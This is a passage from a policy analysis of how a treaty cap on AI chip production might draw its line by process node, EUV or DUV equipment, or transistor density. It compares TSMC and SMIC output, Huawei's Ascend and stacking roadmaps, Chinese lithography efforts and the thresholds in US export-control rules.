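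The designs differ in other ways, but none of these differences is conclusive. STEEL Team and colleagues found that the Helio G99 uses compact logic cells, which keep the die small and cheap. Faster designs also use larger cells in the circuits that limit clock speed. The upper wiring layers vary too. The Helio's wires are already 850 nm apart at layer M9, while the Kirin 9030 keeps much finer pitches up to M11. Both are phone chips, so an unusual stack of metal layers is poor evidence that a wafer holds accelerators.

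Wafers for Nvidia accelerators and phone chips go through the same EUV and DUV scanners, and the same types of machine coat, etch, polish and inspect them. Fab 18, TSMC's flagship plant in Tainan, makes the iPhone's A18 Pro and A19 Pro on its 3 nm lines. Kundojjala and colleagues call it essentially "Apple's fab", but it went from 4 customers in 2020 to 45 in 2025.

On its earnings call for the third quarter of 2026, TSMC said it was converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production and shifting capacity among N7, N5 and N3, according to Wallstreetcn. A fab that an inspector approved as a 5 nm plant might therefore make 3 nm chips later.

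Phones account for 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026. Chiam and colleagues estimate that if TSMC gave a quarter of those to accelerators, it could make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s, provided that the customers could get enough memory and packaging. They also expect some of this shift anyway, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing demand for phones.

The two products are made differently once the wafers leave the fab. TSMC packages iPhone processors with InFO, which keeps the phone thin, and Nvidia's accelerators with CoWoS, which connects the processor to its HBM. Apple and Nvidia don't compete for the same packaging lines today, according to Kundojjala and colleagues, but they may once Apple's largest Mac chips adopt 3D stacking. The draft treaty notes from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describe finished AI chips as easy to tell apart from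 other chips, partly because of their HBM.

### How much non-AI production a cap would catch

Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI accelerators, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12 percent of its 3–5 nm wafers. A cap on all 3–5 nm production that year would have covered about seven other wafers for every wafer of accelerators.

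TSMC's revenue shows that AI's share has since grown quickly. The node figures below come from TSMC (2025), TSMC (2026) and Wallstreetcn's transcript of the earnings call. The 2025 product split comes from Tom's Hardware.

| Share of TSMC's revenue | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | – | 3% | 8% |
| 3 nm | 23% | 30% | 33% |
| 5 nm | 37% | 33% | 28% |
| 7 nm | 14% | 11% | 10% |
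| High-performance computing | 57% | – | 68% |
| Smartphones | 30% | – | 21% |

By the latest figures, a cap on "7 nm and below" would cover 79 percent of TSMC's wafer revenue, and a cap on "5 nm and below" would cover 69 percent. High-performance computing is not the same as AI. Tom's Hardware calls the category broad and somewhat ambiguous, and Culpium's *Apple is Fighting for TSMC Capacity as Nvidia Takes Center Stage* notes that it includes Mac processors.

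Phones' share of TSMC's revenue fell mostly because revenue from other products grew. Total revenue rose from $33.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $46.7 billion a year later, so phone revenue barely changed, from $9.9 billion to $9.8 billion. Higher prices may hide some decline in the number of phone wafers.

Chiam and colleagues put AI's share of 3 nm wafers at just under 60 percent in 2026. That share includes the CPUs and networking chips in AI servers, so accelerators alone take less. The rest goes mainly to phones and CPUs. If the 437,000 phone wafers all held dies of the Kirin's size, they would yield about 170 million phone chips at 0.1 defects per square centimetre. Cars are starting to use the node too, and TSMC (2026) says customers plan more than ten products on N3A, its 3 nm process for vehicles.

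AI's share of 5 nm production is probably much lower. Epoch AI estimates that the world made 3.2–3.5 million wafers at 3–5 nm for 2025's chips. TSMC's revenue split suggests that at least 2 million of them were 5 nm, since 3 nm wafers cost more. About 400,000 of the 3–5 nm wafers, or 12 percent, went to accelerators. If all of those were 5 nm, accelerators took at most about a fifth of that node's production.

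Epoch AI expects 5.9 million chips from Nvidia in 2026. If all of them were Blackwells, with two dies each and 28 good dies per wafer, they would need about 420,000 wafers, again about a fifth of 2025's 5 nm output. Accelerators from other companies and TSMC's conversion of 5 nm equipment raise the share, but most 5 nm wafers probably still go to other products.

Together these estimates give a rough total for 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC's 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) reports 150,000 wafer starts a month at 3 nm in the first half of the year and 180,000 from early in the fourth quarter, or about 1.9 million for the year. If 5 nm output stayed near 2 million, a cap on both nodes would cover roughly 2.3 million wafers of other chips, around 60 percent of the nodes' combined output. The inputs come from different models, so the true share could easily be ten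 percentage points higher or lower.

Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take 86 percent of 3 nm wafers in 2027. If so, a cap on N3 alone would separate AI chips from other chips quite well. But many of the phone chips leaving N3 are moving to N2, where TSMC expects capacity to more than double in 2027, and a cap on "3 nm and below" would still cover them. If the cap excluded N2 to exempt phone chips, accelerator designers could move there too, as AMD already has.

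### Budget phones on EUV and Huawei phones without it

MediaTek's Helio G99 has a 29-square-millimetre die and goes into phones that cost around $100. Although it is very different from a data-centre accelerator, TSMC makes it on N6, a process that uses EUV.

A cap on EUV chips would cover the Helio but not Nvidia's A100, which has 28 times the area, or Huawei's Ascend 950. MediaTek could probably avoid the cap by redesigning the chip for N7, but a $100 phone leaves little money for that. A cap starting at 5 nm would exempt the Helio, but it would also exempt accelerators made on N6 and still cover iPhones.

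At SMIC, phone chips and accelerators share nodes that don't use EUV. Huawei returned to making its own phone processors in late 2023 with the Kirin 9000s on N+2, and used the same process for the next two generations. The Kirin 9030 moved phones to N+3 in late 2025. The Ascend 950, most likely made on N+3, entered mass production a few months later, so the phone chip came first in China as well.

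Huawei's phone chips and AI accelerators also overlap in design. STEEL Team and colleagues identify the AI section of the Kirin 9030 as an Ascend unit, with one "Lite" core and two "Tiny" ones. A cap on 7nm-class chips would cover the large Ascend accelerators but also Huawei's flagship phones, for which the company would have few other sources of processors. Before the Kirin's return, US export controls limited Huawei to 4G versions of Qualcomm's chips.

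### EUV in memory chips

Memory makers also use EUV. Samsung put it on five layers of its 1a generation of DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, in 2021. SK Hynix adopted EUV the same year, and Micron followed in 2025. STEEL Team and colleagues found Samsung's 1a memory on top of a phone's Kirin 9030 Pro processor. EUV machines printed that memory but not the processor, so a cap on every chip made with EUV would cover the memory and miss the processor. Some units of the more expensive Pro Max use memory from the Chinese company CXMT instead, and the cap would cover neither their memory nor their processor.

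Memory uses a lot of EUV capacity even in AI hardware. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin requires roughly 2 million EUV exposures, of which 1.1 million are for 3 nm wafers and about 80,000 for 5 nm wafers. The remaining 800,000 or so are for 170,000 memory wafers, and this works out to nearly five exposures per wafer, close to Samsung's five EUV layers.

Most DRAM isn't HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25 percent cut in consumer devices would free about 7 percent of the world's DRAM, equal to nearly 80 percent of HBM demand. HBM is therefore about 9 percent of DRAM by capacity. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer area as a bit of ordinary DRAM, so HBM accounts for roughly 22 percent of DRAM wafers. A cap on EUV chips that didn't exempt ordinary memory would restrict the memory in phones, PCs and servers far more than it would restrict HBM.

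### Nodes designed for data centres

TSMC has begun to develop some nodes mainly for data-centre chips, so a cap on those nodes could affect fewer other chips. The first is A16, which is unrelated to Apple's phone chip of the same name. In an ordinary chip, the power wires and signal wires share the layers above the transistors. Power loses voltage as it passes down through those layers, and its wires take up space that signal wires could use. A16 puts the power wires on the back of the wafer and connects them directly to the transistors with vertical contacts.

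A16 otherwise resembles N2P, an improved version of TSMC's 2 nm process. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) reports that A16 offers 8–10 percent more speed than N2P at the same power, or 15–20 percent less power at the same speed. The article describes two tracks, with a new node for phones and PCs every year and a new one for AI every two years. *TSMC maps dual-track roadmap to 2029 with A12, A13 and N2U* (Van Gerven, 2026) also identifies backside power as the main feature of the AI track. Kundojjala and colleagues expect phones to skip A16.

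Reports of the first orders mostly fit this picture:

| Reported A16 customer | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Feynman accelerators | Expected in the second half of 2028 |
| Nvidia | Rosa CPU | Under consideration |
| OpenAI | Successor to its first accelerator | Possible |
| Apple | Not named | Expected to be an early customer |

Feynman's date comes from *英伟达加速推进下代芯片架构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, and the rest from TrendForce. All of it is based on press reports and unnamed industry sources. Apple's order doesn't contradict the forecast that phones will skip A16, because the order could be for Mac chips. In that case, a cap on A16 would also cover Macs. The same problem could arise with the Rosa CPU, which Nvidia plans to bring to consumer PCs in 2030, according to 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达Rosa CPU采用台积电A16工艺，搭配背面供电技术* (2026).

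Backside power alone is a poor way to identify an AI accelerator. Intel was the first to ship it, on its 18A node, and used it in Panther Lake, a line of PC processors. TSMC's backside-power node, A16, had earned no revenue as of November 2026, according to *Backside Power Delivery, Explained* (Sean, 2026). A cap on A16 today would therefore not cover any Nvidia accelerator on the market.

Designers could also avoid such a cap later with little loss of performance or efficiency. 李 reports in *专为AI高性能计算设计，台积电1.6nm级A16工艺目标Q4量产* that A16 keeps N2P's gate density and changes as little as possible on the front of the wafer, to make it easy for customers to adopt. Moving a design back to N2P would take some rewiring, but the chip would lose only 7–9 percent of its speed, or use 18–25 percent more power at the same speed. Huawei already accepts a much larger penalty for working without EUV.

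The two tracks aren't fully separate either. Tom's Hardware assigns N2U and A13 to phones and PCs, but TSMC presents them as options for AI, high-performance computing and mobile chips. *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* (Shilov, 2026) reports that A14, due in 2028, has attracted both AI and smartphone customers. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple will take 67 percent of it. TSMC's chief executive expects A14 to become a bigger node than N2, so phones and accelerators will probably still share much of TSMC's newest capacity at the end of the decade.

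## How long a line based on equipment would hold

A treaty's wording can stay fixed for decades while the chips on each side of its line change. A cap on chips made with EUV would lose much of its value if DUV machines could make chips as good as the capped ones. It would also be harder to enforce if a second company began selling advanced lithography machines, because ASML's sales records would no longer cover them all. China is working on both. Huawei also plans to stack dies, which improves a chip without finer printing.

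### Denser chips from the same machines

SMIC can still shrink its chips with the machines it has. STEEL Team and colleagues used their teardown of N+3 to project two further processes that don't use EUV. These are theoretical designs, and SMIC may choose different ones.

| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 (measured) | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113.4 |
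| N+4 (projected) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 137.8 |
| N+5 (projected) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 163.6 |

The projected densities follow from the area of a logic cell. For N+4,

113.4 × (228 × 57) / (198 × 54) ≈ 137.8.

Most of N+4's gain comes from the shorter cell. An N+3 cell has five M0 wires between its power rails, and N+4 would have four. The transistors would then have less height, so SMIC would have to narrow the gap between the two types of transistor in each cell, as Intel did on its Intel 4 process. The gate pitch is less of an obstacle, because Intel reached about 54 nm on its 10 nm process without EUV.

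The wiring is harder because a shorter cell requires M2 to go from a 40 nm pitch to about 35 nm. Double patterning would then start from a 70 nm exposure, which is below the 71 nm physical minimum for an immersion machine, so M2 would need quadruple patterning. M1 would shrink to 36 nm and probably need it too, unless SMIC relaxed that layer to 54 nm and gave up some freedom in routing the wires. N+4 could have four quadruple-patterned layers (the fins, M0, M1 and M2), compared with two on N+3.

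N+5 would take a different approach because the gate pitch can't shrink much further. Even with EUV, chipmakers have found about 48 nm to be the practical limit. SMIC would instead adopt backside power, as TSMC is doing on A16. This would allow a shorter cell, and the M0 pitch could even widen to about 34 nm. But SMIC would have to thin the wafer, align new patterns on its back with the transistors on its front, and add a second set of wiring. STEEL Team and colleagues expect the result to match the density of Intel 18A's faster cells at a much higher cost.

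Epoch AI expects the first Ascend on N+4 in late 2028. DUV chips would then reach the density of TSMC's N5, the process family of Nvidia's H100, in about two years. N+4 and N5 are so close in density that rounding could determine whether a cap starting at N5's density covers N+4.

Higher density won't necessarily give SMIC more computing in total, though. The circuit of a 400-square-millimetre Ascend 950 die would fit into about 329 square millimetres on N+4. No mask counts exist for N+3 or N+4, but WikiChip Fuse's estimates for TSMC, 87 masks for N7 and 115 for an N5 made without EUV, can stand in for them. If defects rise in proportion to the mask count, from 0.2 to 0.26 per square centimetre, each wafer would yield about 13 percent more good dies but need 32 percent more exposures, so each hour of scanner time would yield about 14 percent fewer good dies. N+3 probably needs more masks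 than N7, which would make the loss smaller. Either way, N+4 would improve each chip more than it would increase the output of a fixed set of machines.

SMIC has also licensed its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, so controls aimed at SMIC alone will be less effective, and a treaty body would have more 7nm-class fabs to watch.

### Chinese immersion machines

In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), a Reuters story, identifies the company as Shanghai Aishengna. The company has absorbed teams from two Chinese lithography firms, SMEE and Yuliangsheng. Yuliangsheng began testing a prototype in 2025. SMIC, Hua Hong and the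 memory maker CXMT are due to receive the first machines.

"Mass production" overstates a rate of five machines a year, which *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares with 130 from ASML. Reuters' source said that Aishengna's machine still needed testing and was far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan made the same point about volume manufacturing, where a machine has to maintain its speed and alignment over thousands of wafers.

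7nm-class multipatterning depends on precise alignment, and Aishengna has disclosed nothing about its machine's alignment. Even if the alignment is poor, SMIC could use Chinese machines to print some of N+3's upper wiring layers, which need only single exposures, and keep its ASML machines for the layers that need multipatterning.

Forecasts for a fully competitive machine are much later. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected commercial-scale Chinese immersion machines in the mid-2030s. Five machines a year is too few to count as commercial scale, so the July report doesn't contradict that forecast, although ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presents it as an embarrassment for the forecast. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner that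 can do 7 nm work. Chinese suppliers also hold less than 1 percent of the market for the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines use, so a Chinese scanner alone wouldn't make a fab self-sufficient.

A small number of machines could still matter. If the 20 machines planned for 2027 ran at the American Enterprise Institute's ceiling of 2.4 million exposures a year per machine, they could print 46,000 wafers a month at 87 masks per wafer. At half that speed they could print 23,000, which is more than Nikkei's sources gave for all of China's advanced output in February 2026.

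Restricting ASML's service also wouldn't limit production on DUV machines that Aishengna builds and maintains. *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that ASML's immersion machines can last up to 30 years with proper service but need maintenance from ASML about every six months. CNAS expects China's fleet to degrade significantly within a year without that maintenance. As long as the fleet depends on ASML in this way, a treaty could limit DUV production by limiting service, even for machines that ASML sold long ago.

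### A light source is not yet an EUV machine

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed in December 2025 that China also has a prototype EUV machine, in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Its builders finished it in early 2025 with the help of former ASML engineers, and it fills nearly a whole factory floor, according to TechSpot. It has produced EUV light, but James reported in August 2026 that it still hadn't made any working chips. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

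That same month the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source. Its product page lists more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*. ASML was already using 250-watt sources in 2018 (HardverFokusz.hu, *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be*, 2026). If light were the only limit, a machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour at 250 watts would expose four or five at 15 watts.

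Even that slow machine could print the compute dies for about 70,000 H100s a year, if everything else worked. But Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* points out that a light source alone isn't a scanner. A scanner also needs mirrors that carry the pattern to the wafer with almost no distortion. Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China’s Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine* describes these as a major obstacle, because China has struggled to match the optics of Zeiss, ASML's German supplier. Reliability is another obstacle, since a hundred hours is about four days and a production machine that runs 90 percent of the time works nearly 7,900 hours a year.

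The published dates seem to conflict, partly because they refer to different milestones. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) gives a date for Langdao's source alone, while the experts in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) are referring to a complete, commercially viable machine.

| Milestone | Date | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2028 | Official goal, in Modern Diplomacy |
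| Working chips from the Shenzhen prototype | 2030 | People close to the project, in Modern Diplomacy |
| Mass production of Langdao's light source | 2029–2031 | Li |
| Commercial viability of the prototype | 2030 at the earliest | CNAS |
| A viable Chinese EUV machine | Not before about 2036 | Experts in Jo |

An earlier announcement gives the sceptics some support. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China announced a DUV machine with the same 193 nm light several years ago, and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. He suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade the US to lift its restrictions. But even if the latest of these dates is right, a treaty meant to last for decades has to account for a Chinese EUV machine.

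A Chinese-built EUV machine would make a cap on EUV chips harder to verify, though the cap would still cover the machine's chips. Inspectors can list the world's EUV machines today because one Dutch company sold them all, but they would have to find a secret Chinese machine by other means. The cap would also give Chinese companies a reason to keep improving DUV, because accelerators made with DUV would fall outside it.

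### Stacking dies instead of shrinking transistors

Huawei calls its stacking method LogicFolding. Designers split a block of logic between two dies, so parts of the same circuit sit on different layers. The manufacturer makes the dies separately, polishes them flat and places them face to face. It then joins the copper pads on one directly to the pads on the other, a technique called hybrid bonding. The pads are small enough and close enough together to work almost like another wiring layer.

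Folding lets a signal that used to cross the die on a long horizontal wire take a short vertical one instead. Long wires are slow and need amplifiers, called buffers, along the way. Shorter wires need fewer buffers, which saves area and power and lets the circuit run faster. According to Epoch AI, Huawei reports 54 percent more density, 41 percent less power and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed for its first folded phone chip (2026), which is only partly folded.

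Huawei calculates density by dividing all the transistors in the stack by the area of the package they occupy, so it counts two layers of silicon against the area of one. Its roadmap goes from 155 million transistors per square millimetre in 2025 to 238 million in 2026, 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. Huawei calls the 2031 figure equivalent to a 1.4 nm process.

Huawei also counts transistors differently from STEEL Team and colleagues, whose measure gives figures about 0.74 times as large. On that measure, Huawei's targets are 215 million for 2030 and 295 million for 2031, with all stacked layers counted together. Spread over two layers, the 2030 target is about 108 million per layer, slightly less than N+3 has today, so Huawei could meet it without any progress in lithography. The 2031 target would require either a third layer or about 148 million on each of two layers, which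 is between N+4 and N+5. STEEL Team and colleagues also mention partial use of EUV as a possibility.

Other companies' chips also look much denser when measured by Huawei's method. AMD's MI450X accelerator, which stacks a 2 nm die on a 3 nm one, would score 460 million in 2026, well above Huawei's target for 2031.

A cap based on density therefore has to specify whether it applies to each die or to the whole package. An inspector who cuts open a folded Ascend and measures each die will find 7nm-class silicon, however fast the chip is. A rule that measured density across the whole package would catch the Ascend, but also Huawei's folded phone chips, which will come out first.

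Stacking also uses more silicon, because a two-layer chip takes two dies from the wafer. Folding therefore raises computing per package but does little for computing per wafer. Defects reduce output per wafer further. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's Kirin example, about half of two-die stacks would work with phone dies, 12 percent with dies the size of the Ascend 950's and about 1 percent with dies of 800 square millimetres. Testing dies before bonding would avoid much of this loss, but each die in a folded chip holds only part of the circuit, which probably makes it harder to test.

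Heat is the other problem, because a phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an accelerator draws hundreds. Huawei plans to gain experience with folding in phone chips until 2030 before applying it to its Ascend accelerators.

Huawei could also stack memory on logic. In today's accelerators, data enters and leaves through the edges of the compute die. Doubling the length of the die's sides quadruples its area and computing power but only doubles its edge length, so each arithmetic unit gets less data. Memory bonded to the face of the die could connect across the whole area, so bandwidth would grow as fast as computing power. That would help with the data movement that makes chips on older nodes perform worse than expected from their H100-equivalents.

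This requires bonding machines, not a finer lithography machine, so a treaty that tracked only lithography machines would not cover the equipment. China can still import most bonding machines, and the work draws on an industry where Chinese companies are strong. The memory maker YMTC already uses hybrid bonding for storage chips. China's share of sales at Besi, the Dutch leader in one type of bonding machine, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter.

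### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei plans a new Ascend every year, and expects computing power to double with each of the next two.

| Chip | Planned date | Process | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 2026 | Most likely N+3 | 8,000 | 0.5 |
| Ascend 960 | First and third quarters of 2027 | N+3 | 16,000 | 1.0 |
| Ascend 970 | Fourth quarter of 2028 | Probably N+4 | 32,000 | 2.0 |
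| Ascend 980 | 2029 | – | – | – |
| Ascend 990, the first with LogicFolding | 2030 | – | – | – |

The processes are Epoch AI's estimates. N+4 would be only about 20 percent denser than N+3, so the remaining factor of about 3.3 in the planned fourfold gain has to come mainly from more silicon per package. The 970 would nearly match the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after the B200's launch.

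Huawei set the dates for the 960 in September 2026, when it brought one version forward by nine months and the other by three. TechNode reports that a machine with 4,096 of the chips will reach 8 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 4,000 H100-equivalents. *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026) adds that Huawei wants to join such machines into clusters of up to 512,000 chips. A cluster that size would provide about half a million H100-equivalents, well over half of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

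Epoch AI expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from 6.75 times in 2026 to about 17.5 times in 2027, the ratio between Nvidia's Rubin and the Ascend 950. Under the new schedule, the 960 goes on sale from early 2027, so the lead would be closer to 9 times. Total output may not change much. The 4,096-chip machine has a petabyte of HBM, or about 244 gigabytes per chip, which gives the 960 a TPP of 66 per gigabyte. That is between the figures for the two memory versions of the 950DT, 56 and 83. If memory still limits Huawei, launching the 960 early will produce fewer, faster chips from the same supply.

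### Why the gap in output could widen anyway

Epoch AI's forecasts support a defence of the line. By 2028 SMIC may match N5's density without EUV, but Nvidia may also be further ahead of Huawei in total computing power than it is now. If so, the chips not covered by a cap on EUV would be better than today's but would make up a smaller share of the world's computing power than they do now.

The forecast depends mainly on the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei's share will fall from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it. In the forecast, XMC, a smaller supplier, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, and Nvidia gets 52 percent of the world's HBM in 2026 and 44 percent in each of the next two years.

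| Nvidia's lead if Huawei has only Chinese-made HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing | Nearly 200 times | About 100 times |

On these terms the gap halves. But Nvidia's actual output in 2026 is only 26 times Huawei's, because Huawei also has a stockpile of other memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out that year. With only Chinese-made HBM, Huawei would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, only slightly more than its 880,000 in 2026, while Nvidia's output would grow from 23 million to nearly 100 million.

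The conclusion holds under some generous assumptions. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Measuring output by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic would raise Huawei's share only from 1.4 to 3.2 percent. The least certain input is Nvidia's Rubin Ultra, whose speed and memory aren't settled. Huawei could also keep using slower memory, as in the 950PR, although its roadmap shows no sign of this.

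A cap on EUV chips would stop Nvidia's growth, but this defence compares Huawei with an Nvidia that is free to grow. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030, Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, which lets Huawei produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12–18 percent of Nvidia's projected output for 2028. If a treaty had frozen Nvidia's output at its 2026 level, Huawei's would be 52–78 percent of it.

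Some estimates put China's memory capacity in 2030 at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce Huawei's output to 8–13 million H100-equivalents, still more than a third of Nvidia's output in 2026. Huawei would also need enough logic dies. At the Ascend 950's computing power per wafer, 12–18 million H100-equivalents would take 41,000 to 120,000 wafers a month, depending on yield, while the highest estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 is 60,000 wafers a month.

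## How export controls draw lines by node and machine

Export-control law already sorts chips and factories by node and machine. In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules several times since. The revisions are useful evidence for designing a production cap because they show where the US Bureau of Industry and Security could rely on node or equipment and where it had to add other tests.

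### The 16/14 nm line

Under the US rules, a logic chip is "advanced-node" if its process is 16/14 nm or finer, or if its transistors are non-planar. In a non-planar transistor, current flows through a raised shape, usually a fin, with the gate wrapped around it, rather than along the flat surface of the silicon. Most foundries switched to fins at 16 or 14 nm, so the two tests usually give the same result. But Intel's "22 nm" process had fins in 2011, so its chips count as advanced-node despite the name. Fins are visible under an electron microscope, so the transistor test doesn't depend on what a foundry calls its process.

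This line is about two generations older than EUV, which TSMC first used on N7+. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) names two Nvidia accelerators that the October 2022 controls covered, the A100 and the H100, and TSMC made the A100 without EUV. The Bureau had a good reason to set the line before EUV, because a line at EUV would have permitted a Chinese fab to make chips like the A100.

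The 16/14 nm line covers all the accelerators compared earlier, including Groq's 14 nm chip and the 16 nm Cerebras wafer. It also covers phone processors, even the Helio G99 used in $100 phones. Including phone processors matters less than it would in a cap on chip production, because the definition mainly classifies factories. Exporters need a licence to send many kinds of equipment to a Chinese fab that makes advanced-node chips. A fab that makes phone processors could switch to accelerators, so the Bureau has little reason to exempt it.

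For memory, the Bureau has already had to replace a node name with measurements. In 2022 it defined advanced DRAM by an "18 nm" half-pitch. A standard DRAM cell covers six squares whose sides are one half-pitch long, so an 18 nm cell should measure

6 × 18² = 1,944 square nanometres.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a threshold for memory cell area to the rule. Six weeks later it raised the threshold to 2,600 square nanometers, which corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm, because the first figure came from a theoretical model in an industry roadmap and the cells in real 18 nm memory were larger. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Chinese memory maker CXMT had reportedly recalculated its chips' features to fall outside the 2022 definition. For logic chips, the rule still uses the node name and refers readers to a chart in a 2016 roadmap. The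 rule's test for non-planar transistors makes relying on the name less risky.

### Performance per square millimetre

The controls on finished chips use TPP and performance density, not the node. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. A chip is controlled if it meets the criteria in any row of this table.

| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
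|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density thresholds catch small, fast chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. If Nvidia divided the H100's design into five equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,165, well under 4,800. But each would have the same density as the original, 19.4, so all five would stay in the upper tier. Nvidia would have to divide the design into ten chips, with a TPP of 1,582 each, to get below the lowest threshold. Putting the ten back into one package wouldn't avoid the controls, since TPP adds up all the processing units.

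Only dies with non-planar transistors count towards the area, which stops designers from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap planar silicon. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and 500 square millimetres of non-planar logic has a density of 8.0. If all silicon counted, adding a 200-square-millimetre planar die would lower the density to 5.7 and move the chip to the lower tier. Because the planar die doesn't count, the density stays at 8.0. A chip with only planar transistors has a counted area of zero, so its density is undefined and the TPP limit of 4,800 is the only one that clearly applies.

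Process node therefore affects this rule indirectly, through the transistor type and the amount of computing that fits into a square millimetre. Older accelerators can fall outside the rule. Nvidia's V100, with a TPP of 2,000 and a density of 2.5, is below every threshold.

The Bureau also found that performance alone wasn't enough to decide which chips to control. The controls apply to mid-range chips, those with a TPP below 4,800, only if they are designed or marketed for data centres. Designers can also adjust chips to stay within published limits. After the 2022 rule, Nvidia made versions of its accelerators for China with the links between chips slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau responded in 2023 by adopting TPP and performance density, and Nvidia responded with the H20, which has fewer working cores than the H100.

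### The foundry due diligence rule

The Bureau has tried to stop foundries from making controlled chips for Chinese customers that conceal their identity, as Huawei did when it ordered Ascend dies through Sophgo. But it is difficult to check a chip's TPP in a fab. The Bureau explained in its January 2025 rule that contracts can prevent a foundry from analysing a design file, that performance is hard to work out from the file anyway, and that a customer can have the dies packaged elsewhere into something more powerful.

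Since 2023 the Bureau had told foundries to investigate any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance thresholds. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from a Washington think tank, describes the new rule as lowering that figure to between 30 and 40 billion. The Bureau chose node as the starting point because it is "immediately verifiable by the foundry". The rule works in four steps:

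1. The foundry checks its own process. If a logic chip uses a 16/14 nm or finer node, or non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it is an upper-tier chip for data centres.
2. If the designer is "approved" or "authorised", the designer's own statement of TPP and performance density can remove the presumption.
3. Otherwise, the company that packages the chip can remove it by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. This company must be either the foundry itself, working outside Macau, China and other restricted countries, or a packaging firm that the Bureau has approved.
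4. If nobody can give such a statement, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled accelerator, which requires a licence or a licence exception for export to any country.

In December 2026, the 30 billion limit applies whether or not a package contains HBM. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. Read literally, the text has no higher limit for 2028, which looks like a drafting mistake. Another paragraph reverses the comparison, so foundries must presume that packages *below* the limit are controlled, although the Bureau of Industry and Security's explanation of the rule uses the word "exceeding". The Bureau left both passages unchanged when it republished the text with a correction in February 2025.

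To estimate the transistor count of a package, a company multiplies the area of each advanced logic die by the transistor density of its process, then adds the results. If the total is too close to the limit, the company can count the transistors in the design file instead. The first method is easy to apply to the chips and densities given earlier because it needs only area and density. The laptop chip in the table is hypothetical.

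| Chip | Die area | Process density, millions per mm² | Estimated transistors | Under 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helio G99 phone chip, N6 | 29 mm² | 107.7 | 3 billion | Yes |
| Kirin-sized phone chip, N5 | 140 mm² | 138 | 19 billion | Yes |
| Kirin-sized phone chip, 3 nm | 140 mm² | about 227 | 32 billion | No |
| Large laptop chip, N5 | 400 mm² | 138 | 55 billion | No |
| Ascend 910B die, N7 | 666 mm² | 91.2 | 61 billion | No |
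| Nvidia H100, 5 nm family | 814 mm² | 138 | 112 billion | No |

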